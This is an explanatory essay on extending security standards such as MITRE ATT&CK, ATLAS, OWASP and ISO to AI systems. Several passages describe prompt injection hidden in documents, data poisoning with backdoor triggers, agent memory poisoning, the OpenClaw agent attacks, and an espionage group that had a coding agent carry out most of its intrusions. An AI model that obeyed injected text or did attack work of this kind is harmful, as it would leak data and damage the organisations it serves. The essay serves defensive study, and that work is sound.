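# Extending established security standards to AI systems: OWASP, MITRE ATT&CK, ISO and IT-Grundschutz

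## Security standards, AI systems, and the earlier extensions to mobile and cloud

A security standard is a published document that organisations use to decide how to protect their computers, software and data. The best known come from a few organisations. MITRE is a not-for-profit that runs research centres for the US government. OWASP is a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers work on software security. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, publish joint standards on information technology. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, writes a national catalogue called IT-Grundschutz (roughly, "basic IT protection"). Since about 2020, all of them have been extending their documents to AI systems, much as they earlier did for smartphones and the cloud.

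An AI system consists of a model and the software, data, accounts and infrastructure through which people use it. The model is the trained component that turns input into output, today most often a large language model. Most of the other parts are ordinary IT, which is why established security standards apply to AI systems at all. How far they apply is harder to say and depends on the kind of standard.

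### Five kinds of document

MITRE's ATT&CK is a catalogue of attacks arranged as a grid. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage of a break-in, and the cells below it are techniques for achieving that aim. For example, an intruder who controls one Windows computer may want passwords that open others. This tactic is called Credential Access. One technique under it is OS Credential Dumping, and one of its sub-techniques is reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. The most specific level is the procedure, which describes what a particular attacker did. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the hacking group APT28, which uses the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into LSASS and extract the passwords. An entry also lists the records in which a defender could spot the technique and any measures against it.

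MITRE drew up the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013 for its own exercises, in which one team imitated known attackers on a live part of the company network while another tried to detect them. The public version of May 2015 had 96 techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone in the October 2026 version. Strom and colleagues warn against treating the techniques as a checklist. For example, attackers run `ipconfig`, a command that shows a computer's network settings, but so do ordinary users with connection problems, and an alarm at each use would create more alarms than analysts could handle. There is no ATT&CK certificate. MITRE tests security products against the catalogue, but according to ICANNWiki's *MITRE ATT&CK* the published results carry no scores, rankings or ratings.

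OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks only ten categories of risk. The first is Broken Access Control, which covers applications that let users see or do things they have no right to. On average, 3.73 percent of the applications tested had at least one of the category's 40 weakness types, which come from CWE, a common classification of software weaknesses. Security firms and other donors supplied test results for more than 2.8 million applications, and OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from these data. It took the other two from a survey of practitioners, because years can pass before anyone can test for a new weakness at scale. Supply chain failures, in which the flaw comes from someone else's component, hardly appear in the data. Yet the known vulnerabilities in that category have the highest average scores for ease of exploitation and for impact,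 and survey respondents voted it a top concern. A risk list for a technology with little test history has to rely even more on opinion.

A verification standard sets requirements that a tester can find met or not met, whereas a risk list names dangers. OWASP's verification standard is the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), and OWASP lists 5.0.0 as its latest version. In version 4, OWASP's *5.3.5 Context-specific output encoding is used* covers programs that pass user input to an interpreter such as a database. If such a program cannot use a safer method, it has to neutralise characters with a special meaning, so that nobody can inject a command through a form field. The requirement applies at all three of the standard's levels of strictness. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* describes how companies that commission software write ASVS levels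 into their contracts. This makes proof of compliance worth paying for. OWASP "does not certify any vendors, verifiers or software", according to its *Assessment and Certification*, but it lets others sell assurance as long as they do not call it official. The British Standards Institution (also abbreviated BSI, but unrelated to the German office) sells testing and certification against ASVS and its mobile counterpart.

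ISO/IEC 27001 is a management system standard. It covers the policies and roles by which an organisation handles its security risks, and requires top management to review the whole system at planned intervals. The organisation assesses its own risks and then selects controls, the technical and organisational measures that reduce them. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, describes 93 controls. A company can hold a valid certificate and still run a badly written application, since 27001 does not contain the technical requirements that, according to arc42, ASVS supplies. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) raise the same difficulty for AI, where the right measures depend on the particular system but compliance is a property of the organisation.

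A baseline catalogue spares its users most of the risk analysis. For IT-Grundschutz, the German BSI analysed typical IT in advance and sorted the resulting requirements into modules on topics such as servers, web applications and patching. The module on identity and access management, for example, includes a basic requirement to regulate how the organisation creates and deletes user accounts. An authority with ordinary security needs implements the modules that match its IT. It has to do its own risk analysis only where its security needs are higher or no module fits. A baseline catalogue has no ready-made requirements for a new technology until someone writes the module.

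| Kind | Example | Who writes it | Who uses it | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack catalogue | MITRE ATT&CK | MITRE, with outside contributors | Defenders, threat analysts, red teams (hired or in-house attackers) | None |
| Ranked risk list | OWASP Top 10 | OWASP volunteers | Developers, trainers | None |
| Verification standard | OWASP ASVS | OWASP volunteers | Testers, developers, buyers of software | None from OWASP; private firms sell their own |
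| Management system standard | ISO/IEC 27001 | Experts from national standards bodies | Managers, auditors | Yes, for the organisation, from an accredited body |
| Baseline catalogue | IT-Grundschutz | German BSI | Public authorities, companies | Yes, an ISO 27001 certificate "on the basis of IT-Grundschutz", from the German BSI |

### One request through a company assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that runs on a language model. An accounts clerk types, "Have we paid the printing firm's October invoice? If not, can you tell them when we will?"

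The clerk has logged in, so the application can identify who made the request and which records that person may see. It then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. The operator's instructions come first (be brief, never disclose bank details), followed by the conversation so far and the clerk's question. A retrieval component searches the company's documents and mail, finds the invoice and two messages from the printer, and adds them to the context. The model receives the context as one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text. It generates its output one token at a time, usually drawing each from a set of probabilities for the next token.

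Some of that output goes to other software instead of the clerk. To look up a payment, the model writes a line in an agreed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software outside the model reads this tool call, runs the query under some account and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. The result shows that payment is due on Friday. The model then writes a second tool call to send the printer an email, and finishes with a sentence for the clerk. A log stores the question, the tool calls and the answer. An AI system that acts through tools in this way is an agent.

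An AI system contains many assets that an attacker might want. The model's parameters are expensive to train. Anyone who changes the training data, the document store or the operator's instructions can change the system's behaviour. The context may contain confidential text, and the accounts behind the tools can be used to move money or send mail. The log contains copies of much of this information.

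Prompt injection is text in a model's context that the model receives as material to work on but follows as an instruction, against the operator's wishes. Suppose the printer's invoice contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, to send the last ten invoices to an outside address. The clerk cannot see it, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may use the mail tool to carry it out. A user can also type such text directly into the question.

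The other main attacks are older. Bezombes and colleagues define them in a March 2023 table that does not include prompt injection. In data poisoning, the attacker alters data, or the model itself, to steer the model's behaviour, perhaps by planting a back door triggered by a certain phrase. This usually happens during training. It is easiest where a system keeps learning from data it collects in operation, because checking the quality of such data in real time is very hard. Attackers can also poison the documents that retrieval draws on, for example by putting a false payment date in a stored contract. This is close to prompt injection, in which the attacker would instead hide an instruction to the assistant in the contract.

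In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for small changes to a single input that cause large changes in the output. For example, a fraud filter might accept the scan of a forged invoice after a few pixels have changed. An attacker can steal a model without a break-in by sending it many well-chosen queries, recording the answers and training a copy on them, though a leak of the parameter values is faster. Similar queries can reveal what the training data contained. Bezombes and colleagues also list a form of denial of service specific to models, the "sponge example", which is an input that makes the model compute for as long as possible.

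### How the standards absorbed phones and the cloud

None of these standards was originally written with AI in mind, and most weren't written with phones or the cloud in mind either. Bezombes and colleagues explain that each time a new technology appears, a standards body must decide whether and how its existing provisions apply, or whether the technology is different enough to need its own techniques. Standards bodies have answered this question in three ways.

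MITRE added cloud entries to its existing Enterprise catalogue because most of the people it consulted regarded the cloud as an extension of a company's network. MITRE's *Updates* (2019) lists 36 new or revised techniques in that year's October release, along with new platforms such as Amazon Web Services and Office 365. Defenders could then follow an attacker from an office laptop into a cloud account in a single catalogue. Lateral Movement, the tactic of getting from one machine to the next, now also covered the use of a stolen browser cookie or access token to enter a cloud service.

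The main weakness of ATT&CK's extension to the cloud was a lack of evidence. ATT&CK's entries are supposed to be based on what attackers have done, but public reports of cloud incidents were scarce. Organisations still wanted the catalogue to cover the cloud because they saw attackers operating there, the MITRE engineer Blake Strom explained in Route Fifty's *MITRE updates ATT&CK for the cloud* (2019). MITRE took almost all the ideas for cloud techniques from outside contributors. Any catalogue of attacks on a young technology is likely to face the same shortage of evidence.

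Phones, by contrast, got separate companion catalogues. MITRE published ATT&CK for Mobile in 2017 with its own matrix, which now has 78 techniques. OWASP was drafting a mobile verification standard, MASVS, the same year. In the foreword to OWASP's April 2017 draft, Bernhard Mueller recalled that many people's first reflex had been to treat phones as small computers and apps as classic software. That approach didn't work. For example, a desktop virus scanner searches other programs' files for known patterns, but a phone's operating system isolates each app in a sandbox, so the scanner cannot reach other apps' files. Some familiar web and desktop flaws also mattered less on phones, while device loss and theft mattered more.

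The mobile standard, MASVS, began as a copy of ASVS and was then rewritten around the data on the phone. One typical requirement is "No sensitive data is written to application logs." MASVS has a basic level for all apps and a stricter one for apps such as mobile banking. A further set of requirements addresses tampering and reverse engineering, for cases where the person holding the phone may be the attacker. A separate mobile standard has room for this threat, which would fit poorly in a standard for web servers. MASVS covers the app and its network traffic but still refers testers to standards such as ASVS for the servers behind the app.

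Someone also has to maintain the second document. Open Security Architecture's *OWASP Mobile Application Security Verification Standard v2.1* lists 24 requirements in eight groups, so the mobile standard has stayed compact and current. By contrast, droidcon (2024) dates the editions of OWASP's mobile risk list to 2014, 2016 and 2024, so developers worked from the same ranking for eight years. Guardsquare (2025), a vendor of app protection, regards the list as an awareness tool and looks to the verification standard for assurance.

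ISO and IEC extended ISO/IEC 27002 to the cloud by adding a layer of guidance and leaving the standard itself unchanged. ISO published the first edition of this guidance, ISO/IEC 27017, in December 2015 (ISO, 2015) and dates the second to July 2026 (ISO, 2026). The document goes through the controls in ISO/IEC 27002 and adds advice on security for cloud services where needed. The draft of the second edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2025), uses segregation of duties as an example. The general control applies to any organisation, and a cloud customer can derive from it that the people who administer the service should be separate from those who only use it. Other controls need very little added advice, and all fourteen on physical security fit on about a page of the draft. The new edition also adds four controls of its own where ISO/IEC 27002 had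 no suitable one.

This is the least disruptive way to extend a standard. Existing policies, audits and certificates remain valid, and IsecT (2026), in *ISO/IEC 27017*, reports that ISO has no plans for a certifiable cloud standard; cloud providers are still certified against ISO/IEC 27001. But when the underlying standard changes, the added layer is out of date until it is revised too. ISO reorganised 27002 in 2022 and began updating the matching cloud guidance that year, but the update took until 2026. Until then, the cloud guidance still referred to the superseded set of controls.

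Bezombes and colleagues favour guidance as the starting point for AI too. They argue that AI is in essence software, so measures for software carry over once someone explains how. For example, they describe data poisoning as a form of data manipulation, for which quality standards already contain good practice, but an engineer who looks up "poisoning" in those standards will find nothing. They concede that explanation will not always be enough, since some of the needed techniques are still being researched. All three routes are in use for AI. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK includes AI-focused techniques among its Enterprise entries, MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's AISVS are sister catalogues of attacks and requirements respectively, and ISO/IEC 27090 provides guidance on threats to AI systems.

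### Shared responsibility, and the model provider as a third party

The cloud brought a second difficulty, which had more to do with contracts than with attacks. When a company rents computing, neither it nor the provider can secure the result alone. The provider secures the data centre and the hardware and isolates customers from one another. The customer decides who gets an account, how to configure the service and what data to put there. Security practitioners call this division shared responsibility, and it varies by product. For example, customers have to patch the operating system on a bare virtual machine they rent, but the provider does this when they rent finished software. The danger is that a task goes undone because each side believes the other is doing it.

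ISO/IEC 27017 addresses the division of responsibility between cloud customers and providers by setting out advice for both side by side. Two of its four added controls call for shared roles and an agreement about them. The other two cover the separation of customers on the same machines and cloud services that staff use without permission. Auditors can check the provider's part against catalogues such as the German BSI's C5. IsecT finds the ISO model too simple even for the cloud, because it describes one customer dealing with one provider, while real services depend on changing chains of suppliers.

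The company assistant involves a further party, the firm that trained the model. In the earlier example of the invoice with the hidden line, the company let incoming mail into the context, and whoever built the application allowed the mail tool to send without asking the clerk. The model provider trained the model to resist such text, but the company can only estimate from outside how well that training worked. Each of them could have prevented the loss, and each can blame the others with some justification. The cloud provider has no obvious part in the loss, since its machines ran everything correctly.

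Other duties fall almost entirely on the model provider, although the company bears the damage. Only the provider can inspect the training data for poisoning. If the provider replaces the model behind the same interface, the company's earlier tests were run on a model it no longer uses. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers avoids this problem, but must operate a component trained by someone else, possibly someone with whom it has no contract.

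### Four assumptions behind the older standards

The phone's sandbox blocked virus scanners from reading other programs' files, which they relied on doing. This showed that a new technology can break an unstated assumption behind a security practice. The older standards rest on four such assumptions, which seldom needed stating because they hold well enough for ordinary software.

One assumption behind established security standards is that a machine can tell code from data. OWASP's *Secure Database Access* recommends parameterised queries, which rely on this distinction. The program sends the database a command with placeholders and supplies the values separately. If a customer enters a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, as a surname, the database stores it as text and doesn't execute it. A language model's context has no such placeholders. The operator's instructions and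 a supplier's invoice arrive as the same sort of tokens. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to respect the marks, but this is learned behaviour, and no parser enforces the boundary.

Testing depends on repeatable behaviour. OWASP's mobile standard treats it as normal practice for testers to keep "scripts to reliably and repeatedly exploit an issue". A pass-or-fail requirement makes sense only if the system behaves the same way each time. A model that samples its tokens from a probability distribution may ignore a hidden instruction nineteen times and obey it the twentieth. Bezombes and colleagues add that machine learning systems accept too many possible inputs for exhaustive testing, and that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. A tester who tries one wording therefore learns little about how the model will respond to another.

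Vulnerability management also assumes that engineers can locate a fault and patch it. A CVE number identifies a single vulnerability in a particular product, CWE classifies the underlying weakness, CVSS scores the severity, and an update normally fixes the problem. OWASP could draw on about 175,000 CVE records with a CWE classification for its 2025 ranking. But when a model follows a hidden instruction, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The tendency lies somewhere in billions of parameters, and retraining that weakens it can alter other behaviour. Bezombes and colleagues note that the opacity of some models may hinder ordinary software quality assurance.

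Finally, under the standards, every component should have an owner who knows where it came from and is responsible for its condition. Asset inventories, supplier agreements and patch deadlines all depend on this. The origins of AI components are often harder to trace. Training data come from many sources and are transformed repeatedly, and developers build on other people's models, some of them open source. Bezombes and colleagues found that existing standards largely did not address how to trace data and components through their life cycle. Ownership is even less clear for the text in the assistant's context, which influences its behaviour while it runs and can come from anyone who knows the company's email address.

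## MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS: cataloguing how AI systems are attacked

An attack catalogue is less affected than other standards when these assumptions fail, because it records what attackers do and contains no guarantees about the system under attack. But it does require that someone has observed the attacks and that they can be broken down into steps defenders elsewhere would recognise. AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Many of the known attacks on AI systems are researchers' demonstrations, and when an AI agent carries out an attack itself, part of the danger lies in how it links the steps.

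### How an ATT&CK entry works

ATT&CK gives every tactic and technique a number. OS Credential Dumping is T1003, and its sub-technique of reading LSASS memory is T1003.001. When an incident report includes one of these numbers, a team at another company can look up the technique and search its own logs for it, whatever either company calls it internally.

An entry links to mitigations, which are measures against the technique, and to a detection strategy. MITRE introduced detection strategies in version 18 in October 2025, when it reworked the defensive side of the catalogue, as SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reports. A strategy describes a general approach to spotting a technique, and the "analytics" beneath it turn the approach into rules for one platform. For LSASS, the strategy might be to look for programs that open the process's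 memory without good reason, and the Windows analytic would name the log events to combine. Version 20, released in October 2026, lists 703 detection strategies for company networks, almost as many as there are techniques and sub-techniques. It lists only 44 mitigations because a general measure such as restricting accounts works against many techniques.

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". ATT&CK normally leaves out attacks that have worked only in a laboratory until they are seen in real use. This rule spares defenders from preparing for every conceivable attack, but it leaves gaps, such as the early one in cloud coverage.

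Defenders mostly use ATT&CK to find gaps. A bank's security team might list the techniques of groups known to attack banks and check which ones its own monitoring would detect. The result is often a matrix with coloured cells, which is easy to misread. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), which does research jointly with companies, examined 144 detection rules for Windows logs. It concluded that a mapping to ATT&CK does not by itself show how good the detection is (MITRE CTID, *Blog Posts*). A rule that recognises one password-stealing program by its file name colours the same cell as a rule that catches any program reading LSASS memory.

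### ATLAS: the same grid for AI

ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, applies this grid to attacks on AI systems. According to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), 14 of the 16 columns, or tactics, in that month's version were imported from ATT&CK. In the July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), 14 of the 16 tactics also refer to an ATT&CK counterpart, though MITRE has adapted many of the definitions. Persistence, for example, means keeping access to a system across restarts and changed passwords. In ATLAS, an attacker may also keep access by leaving behind poisoned training data or a manipulated model.

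The two tactics without a counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to querying it through a public interface. It also includes access to the physical place where a system collects its data, so somebody who can stick a label on a road sign has a form of access to the model in a passing car. AI Attack Staging is the preparation of an attack on a particular model. For example, an attacker who wants to get a forged invoice past a fraud filter could train a proxy, a stand-in for the real model, and use it to test small changes to the scan. MITRE notes that some of this work happens offline and is therefore hard to mitigate. In the invoice example, the company's logs would show only the finished forgery.

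ATLAS includes tactics for Command and Control and Lateral Movement, which MITRE's data show it added in April 2024 and October 2025 respectively. Critics who say ATLAS lacks them are relying on an old version. Lateral Movement covers how an attacker moves from one part of an AI environment to another, such as from a data scientist's notebook to the training pipeline or the retrieval database. MITRE adds that AI agents may be attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

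ATLAS also differs from ATT&CK in accepting demonstrations as well as real attacks as evidence, and since autumn 2025 it has labelled each technique by maturity. MITRE defines a technique as "Feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. In the technique AI Service API, for example, an attacker hides commands to a compromised computer in the normal traffic of an AI service. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, lists this technique as "Realized" and cites Microsoft's November 2025 report on SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through an OpenAI interface.

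The ATLAS label reflects what has been documented about a technique, which is only loosely related to how often attackers use it. ATLAS rates searching preprint servers for a victim's research as demonstrated, but searching journals and conference proceedings as feasible. This is probably because someone has written up a case involving preprints, not because attackers ignore journals and proceedings. A single well-described incident is enough for the top rating, while a common attack may never get it if victims don't disclose it.

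ATLAS is also growing much faster than ATT&CK. It had 30 techniques in October 2021 and 66 in version 5.0.0 of autumn 2025. Version 5.1.0 that November had 84, along with 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. *MITRE ATLAS*, a third-party capture of the May 2026 data, lists 101 techniques, about 50% more than version 5.0.0 had well under a year earlier. ATT&CK's matrix for company networks grew from 222 to 227 techniques between April and October 2026.

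Much of the growth concerns agents. MITRE developed a batch of new techniques for version 5.0.0 with the security firm Zenity, and several of them could be used against the company assistant from the earlier example. An attacker might get it to email confidential invoices to outsiders (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation) or search the document store for passwords left in a file (RAG Credential Harvesting). If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, the attacker might plant a false instruction in its memory that takes effect weeks later (AI Agent Context Poisoning).

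*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project involving companies such as Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. The rising number of ATLAS entries therefore partly reflects how many people are now looking for attacks. MITRE has also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, while ATT&CK has major releases twice a year.

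### OpenClaw in both catalogues

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer without continuous supervision. Users extend it with "skills", small packages that other people publish. In January and February 2026, security researchers reported a series of problems with it. On 9 February, fifteen days after the earliest report, MITRE (2026) published an analysis of four cases in ATLAS terms.

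In one case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The configuration files contained credentials for connected services, and the researcher gained full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran, by typing requests into the chat window. In another case, researchers published a skill containing a malicious prompt. They exploited flaws in the skill registry to make the package look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. In a third case, the user only had to click a link to a web page, which changed the agent's settings through the user's browser, switched off the request for confirmation and ran commands on the computer itself.

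The fourth case, by researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer, makes the most use of the model, and the table maps its steps to both catalogues. MITRE's analysis lists only ATLAS techniques. For each step, the ATT&CK column gives the nearest entry in version 20, as listed in Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*.

| Step | ATT&CK version 20 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker prepares a web page with hidden instructions | Stage Capabilities (T1608) | Resource Development tactic |
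| The agent reads the page and follows the instructions | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Forged control markers get the model to call a tool, which runs the attacker's script | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) for the script, nothing for the tool call | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| The script adds instructions to the agent's future system prompts | No technique of its own | AI Agent Context Poisoning, Modify AI Agent Configuration |
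| The agent takes new commands from the attacker's server | Command and Control tactic, for the traffic | AI Agent (AML.T0108) |
| The agent's memory keeps web text and user commands side by side, with no trust levels | None | None |

Both catalogues cover the start of the attack, but they differ on how the attacker keeps control of the agent. ATT&CK's Persistence column has 22 techniques, including new user accounts, altered system services and scheduled jobs, but none for a sentence added to the text that an agent reads each time it starts. A defender who worked through the column could miss that change. MITRE's *AI Agent* describes the outcome, in which the victim's own agent fetches and executes the attacker's commands. The attacker hardly needs traditional malware because the agent already has permission to run programs and reach the internet.

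The memory in the last row has no number in either catalogue because it is a design flaw, and both catalogues cover attacker behaviour. Vulnerability databases do cover design flaws, but the case record in PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* shows no CVE number, even though it lists 18 steps and 17 techniques. The one-click attack has a CVE number, and most of its steps fit ATT&CK. For example, a user opens a malicious link (User Execution, T1204) and the attacker breaks out of the container (Escape to Host, T1611). The prompt injection in HiddenLayer's attack would have had no ATT&CK number at the time, because version 18 was in force in February 2026 and Rees marks both prompt injection entries as new in version 20.

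MITRE's analysis supports the case for a fast, specialised catalogue, with some reservations. MITRE counts seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", yet several entries in its table, such as Modify AI Agent Configuration, had been in ATLAS since autumn 2025. The mitigation column reads "Still Under Investigation" for that technique and for the escape from the container. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says that the team used the cases to deduce "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. But researchers carried out all four attacks, so the recurring techniques are those they found convenient or interesting to show, and criminals may settle on others.

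### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

OpenClaw was the target of these attacks, but attackers can also use AI as a tool. The largest attempt so far to describe this use in ATT&CK's terms comes from Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK version 18. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

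Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About 69 percent used Claude to develop capabilities (T1587), nearly always malware, and 65 percent used it to disguise files or code (T1027). Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network. Requests shifted slightly over the year, with fewer for standalone malware and more for tasks such as listing a system's accounts, which implies that the attacker already has access.

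Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up ratings for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so one zero makes the whole risk zero. The researchers chose addition because they wanted to notice cases such as someone who has built working malware but has no known victim yet. As they acknowledge, the score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the period to 56.1 percent in the second, though better detection may account for some of the rise.

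In these data, the number of techniques attackers used was only weakly related to how dangerous they were, with a correlation of 0.27. The kind of help an account asked for mattered more. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, compared with a median of 16 techniques per account, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

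The difference was that an AI agent did most of the work. GTG-1002 ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a computer set up for hacking and connected it to ordinary penetration-testing tools. The agent then executed commands, examined the results and decided what to try next. According to VentureBeat, it carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations, against about 30 targets. ATT&CK has numbers for logging in to another machine over SSH (T1021.004) and for packing up stolen data (T1560), but none for an AI system that gets from one to the other on its own. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing columns, for behaviour such as autonomous choice of targets, and say that Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

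The sample contains only users of Anthropic's products whom the company caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail to map. It also shows only what they asked Claude to do, which may be a small part of an operation. Someone who had Claude write malware and then moved through the network by hand would appear in the data as a malware author. The 6.5 percent figure for lateral movement is therefore weak evidence of how common it is in attacks generally. Every observation fitted an ATT&CK category, but this says little about the framework's coverage, because the analysis was designed to extract ATT&CK techniques and would have had no category for anything else.

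Their argument about orchestration also relies heavily on a single actor. The model's contribution is one of the three parts of the score, so a group that leaves most of the work to the model will tend to score high. The break-ins are better evidence that GTG-1002 was dangerous. The number of techniques was always a poor measure of danger, with or without AI, because an attacker may need only one. Defenders can already use Attack Flow, a tool from CTID, to record the steps of an attack as a connected sequence.

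Still, Attack Flow shows the order of the steps, which looks much the same whether a person or a model chose it. The distinction matters for defence because an agent can attack many targets in parallel and continue while its operator sleeps, so a response plan that gives an analyst half a day may be too slow. The harder problem with giving orchestration its own ATT&CK technique number is evidence. Anthropic could see that an AI system was making the decisions because it had the prompts. A victim usually has only its own logs, which record the same SSH login in either case. A useful entry would need a detection strategy based on something the victim can observe, perhaps the pace of the commands, or it would depend on model providers to report what they see.

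### What versions 19 and 20 changed

MITRE has published two major versions of ATT&CK since the period covered by Anthropic's study. The main change in version 19, released in April 2026, had little to do with AI. According to MITRE, it split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth for hiding and Defense Impairment for disabling or weakening defences. Defense Evasion was the largest category in the study, used by 84 percent of accounts, so anyone comparing next year's accounts with these will first have to reclassify the old observations under the new tactics.

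Version 19 did deal with attackers' use of AI, but cautiously. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) summarises MITRE's approach as focusing on behaviour rather than tools, because AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but leaves the underlying actions unchanged. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) supports this view, reporting that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August found AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing known methods. On this reasoning, a phishing email written by a language model is still phishing and doesn't need a new technique number.

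ATT&CK version 20, released in October 2026, lists the two prompt injection techniques under Execution and adds a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Defenders can use the entry to look up the techniques involved in that attack.

None of this is the category that Guru and colleagues asked for. ATT&CK has 15 tactics for company networks, the same number as in version 19, and the release notes list the same kinds of object as before, including techniques, campaigns, mitigations and analytics. The prompt injection entries describe an attack on somebody else's AI system, whereas GTG-1002 used its own to attack ordinary networks. The campaign entry comes closer, but it records one past operation, so a security team can't use it to mark that a new attacker works in the same way.

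### One catalogue or two

MITRE now describes prompt injection in both ATLAS and ATT&CK. ATLAS distinguishes direct injection, indirect injection and a triggered form that waits for a user action or system event. ATT&CK has separate entries for direct and indirect injection. A company that maps its detection rules to both catalogues has to track which entries correspond, and the catalogues can diverge. For example, the July 2026 version of ATLAS still has the single Defense Evasion tactic that ATT&CK split in April.

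This upkeep is one argument for a merged catalogue. A better one is that a single break-in can begin with techniques from ATT&CK and continue with techniques from ATLAS. For example, an attacker might steal an employee's password by phishing, find the settings file of the company's AI assistant and have the assistant mail out the customer list. The analyst who investigates the break-in needs to see the whole path in one place. MITRE added the cloud to ATT&CK's existing matrix in 2019 for the same reason, and an AI agent with a mailbox and a login is at least as much a part of the company's network as a rented server.

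But a merged catalogue would need one rule on evidence. Under ATT&CK's rule, it could not have listed any technique based on the OpenClaw cases alone, because no criminal was involved in them. Users of agents would have had to wait for the first victims before the techniques were listed. Under ATLAS's looser rule, security teams that use ATT&CK to learn what attackers actually do would have to separate those techniques from laboratory results. The maturity label would help, but only if the many products and spreadsheets that use ATT&CK numbers also used it. ATLAS also has entries that would be of little use to a network defender. For example, nobody in a company's security operations centre can detect a stranger training a proxy model at home, although the people who build the fraud filter should know about the technique.

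The case for separation is therefore strong for attacks on the model itself and for techniques that no real attacker has yet tried, but weak for attacks on agents inside company networks, where the same analysts have to deal with the consequences. New techniques could start in ATLAS and receive an ATT&CK number once attackers use them against companies. Prompt injection followed roughly this path, as it was in ATLAS by autumn 2025 and was added to ATT&CK a year later. The persistence step in HiddenLayer's attack is an obvious candidate to go next. Many ATLAS entries already carry the number of their ATT&CK counterpart, which would make this arrangement easier to adopt.

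Merging the two catalogues would not help classify orchestration, however. ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, whereas GTG-1002 used an AI system to attack ordinary ones. If that behaviour is given a technique ID, it belongs in ATT&CK whether or not ATLAS continues to exist.

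## OWASP: from ranked risk lists to testable requirements

ATT&CK and ATLAS describe hundreds of techniques, more than a team building an AI application can work through before a release. OWASP publishes short ranked lists to help such teams set priorities. Since June 2026 it has also had AISVS, a verification standard for AI systems that teams can use to check their applications. Rankings need records of what goes wrong in practice, and requirements need repeatable tests, but such records and tests are hard to get for language models.

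### A vote checked against 7,714 incidents

The OWASP GenAI Security Project published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, on 3 August 2026. Hundreds of practitioners vote on which risks matter most, and the first two editions relied on that vote alone. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the list began.

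For the new edition, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Classifier software found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. The vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders said that a single noisy year of data should not override practitioners' judgement, but a wide gap between the two should be able to change an entry's rank.

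The table lists the ten entries, with an example of each from the company assistant.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What could go wrong in the company assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | A hidden line in an invoice makes it mail invoices to an outsider |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | It quotes a colleague's salary from a retrieved document |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | It only needs to read payment records, but its account can also change them |
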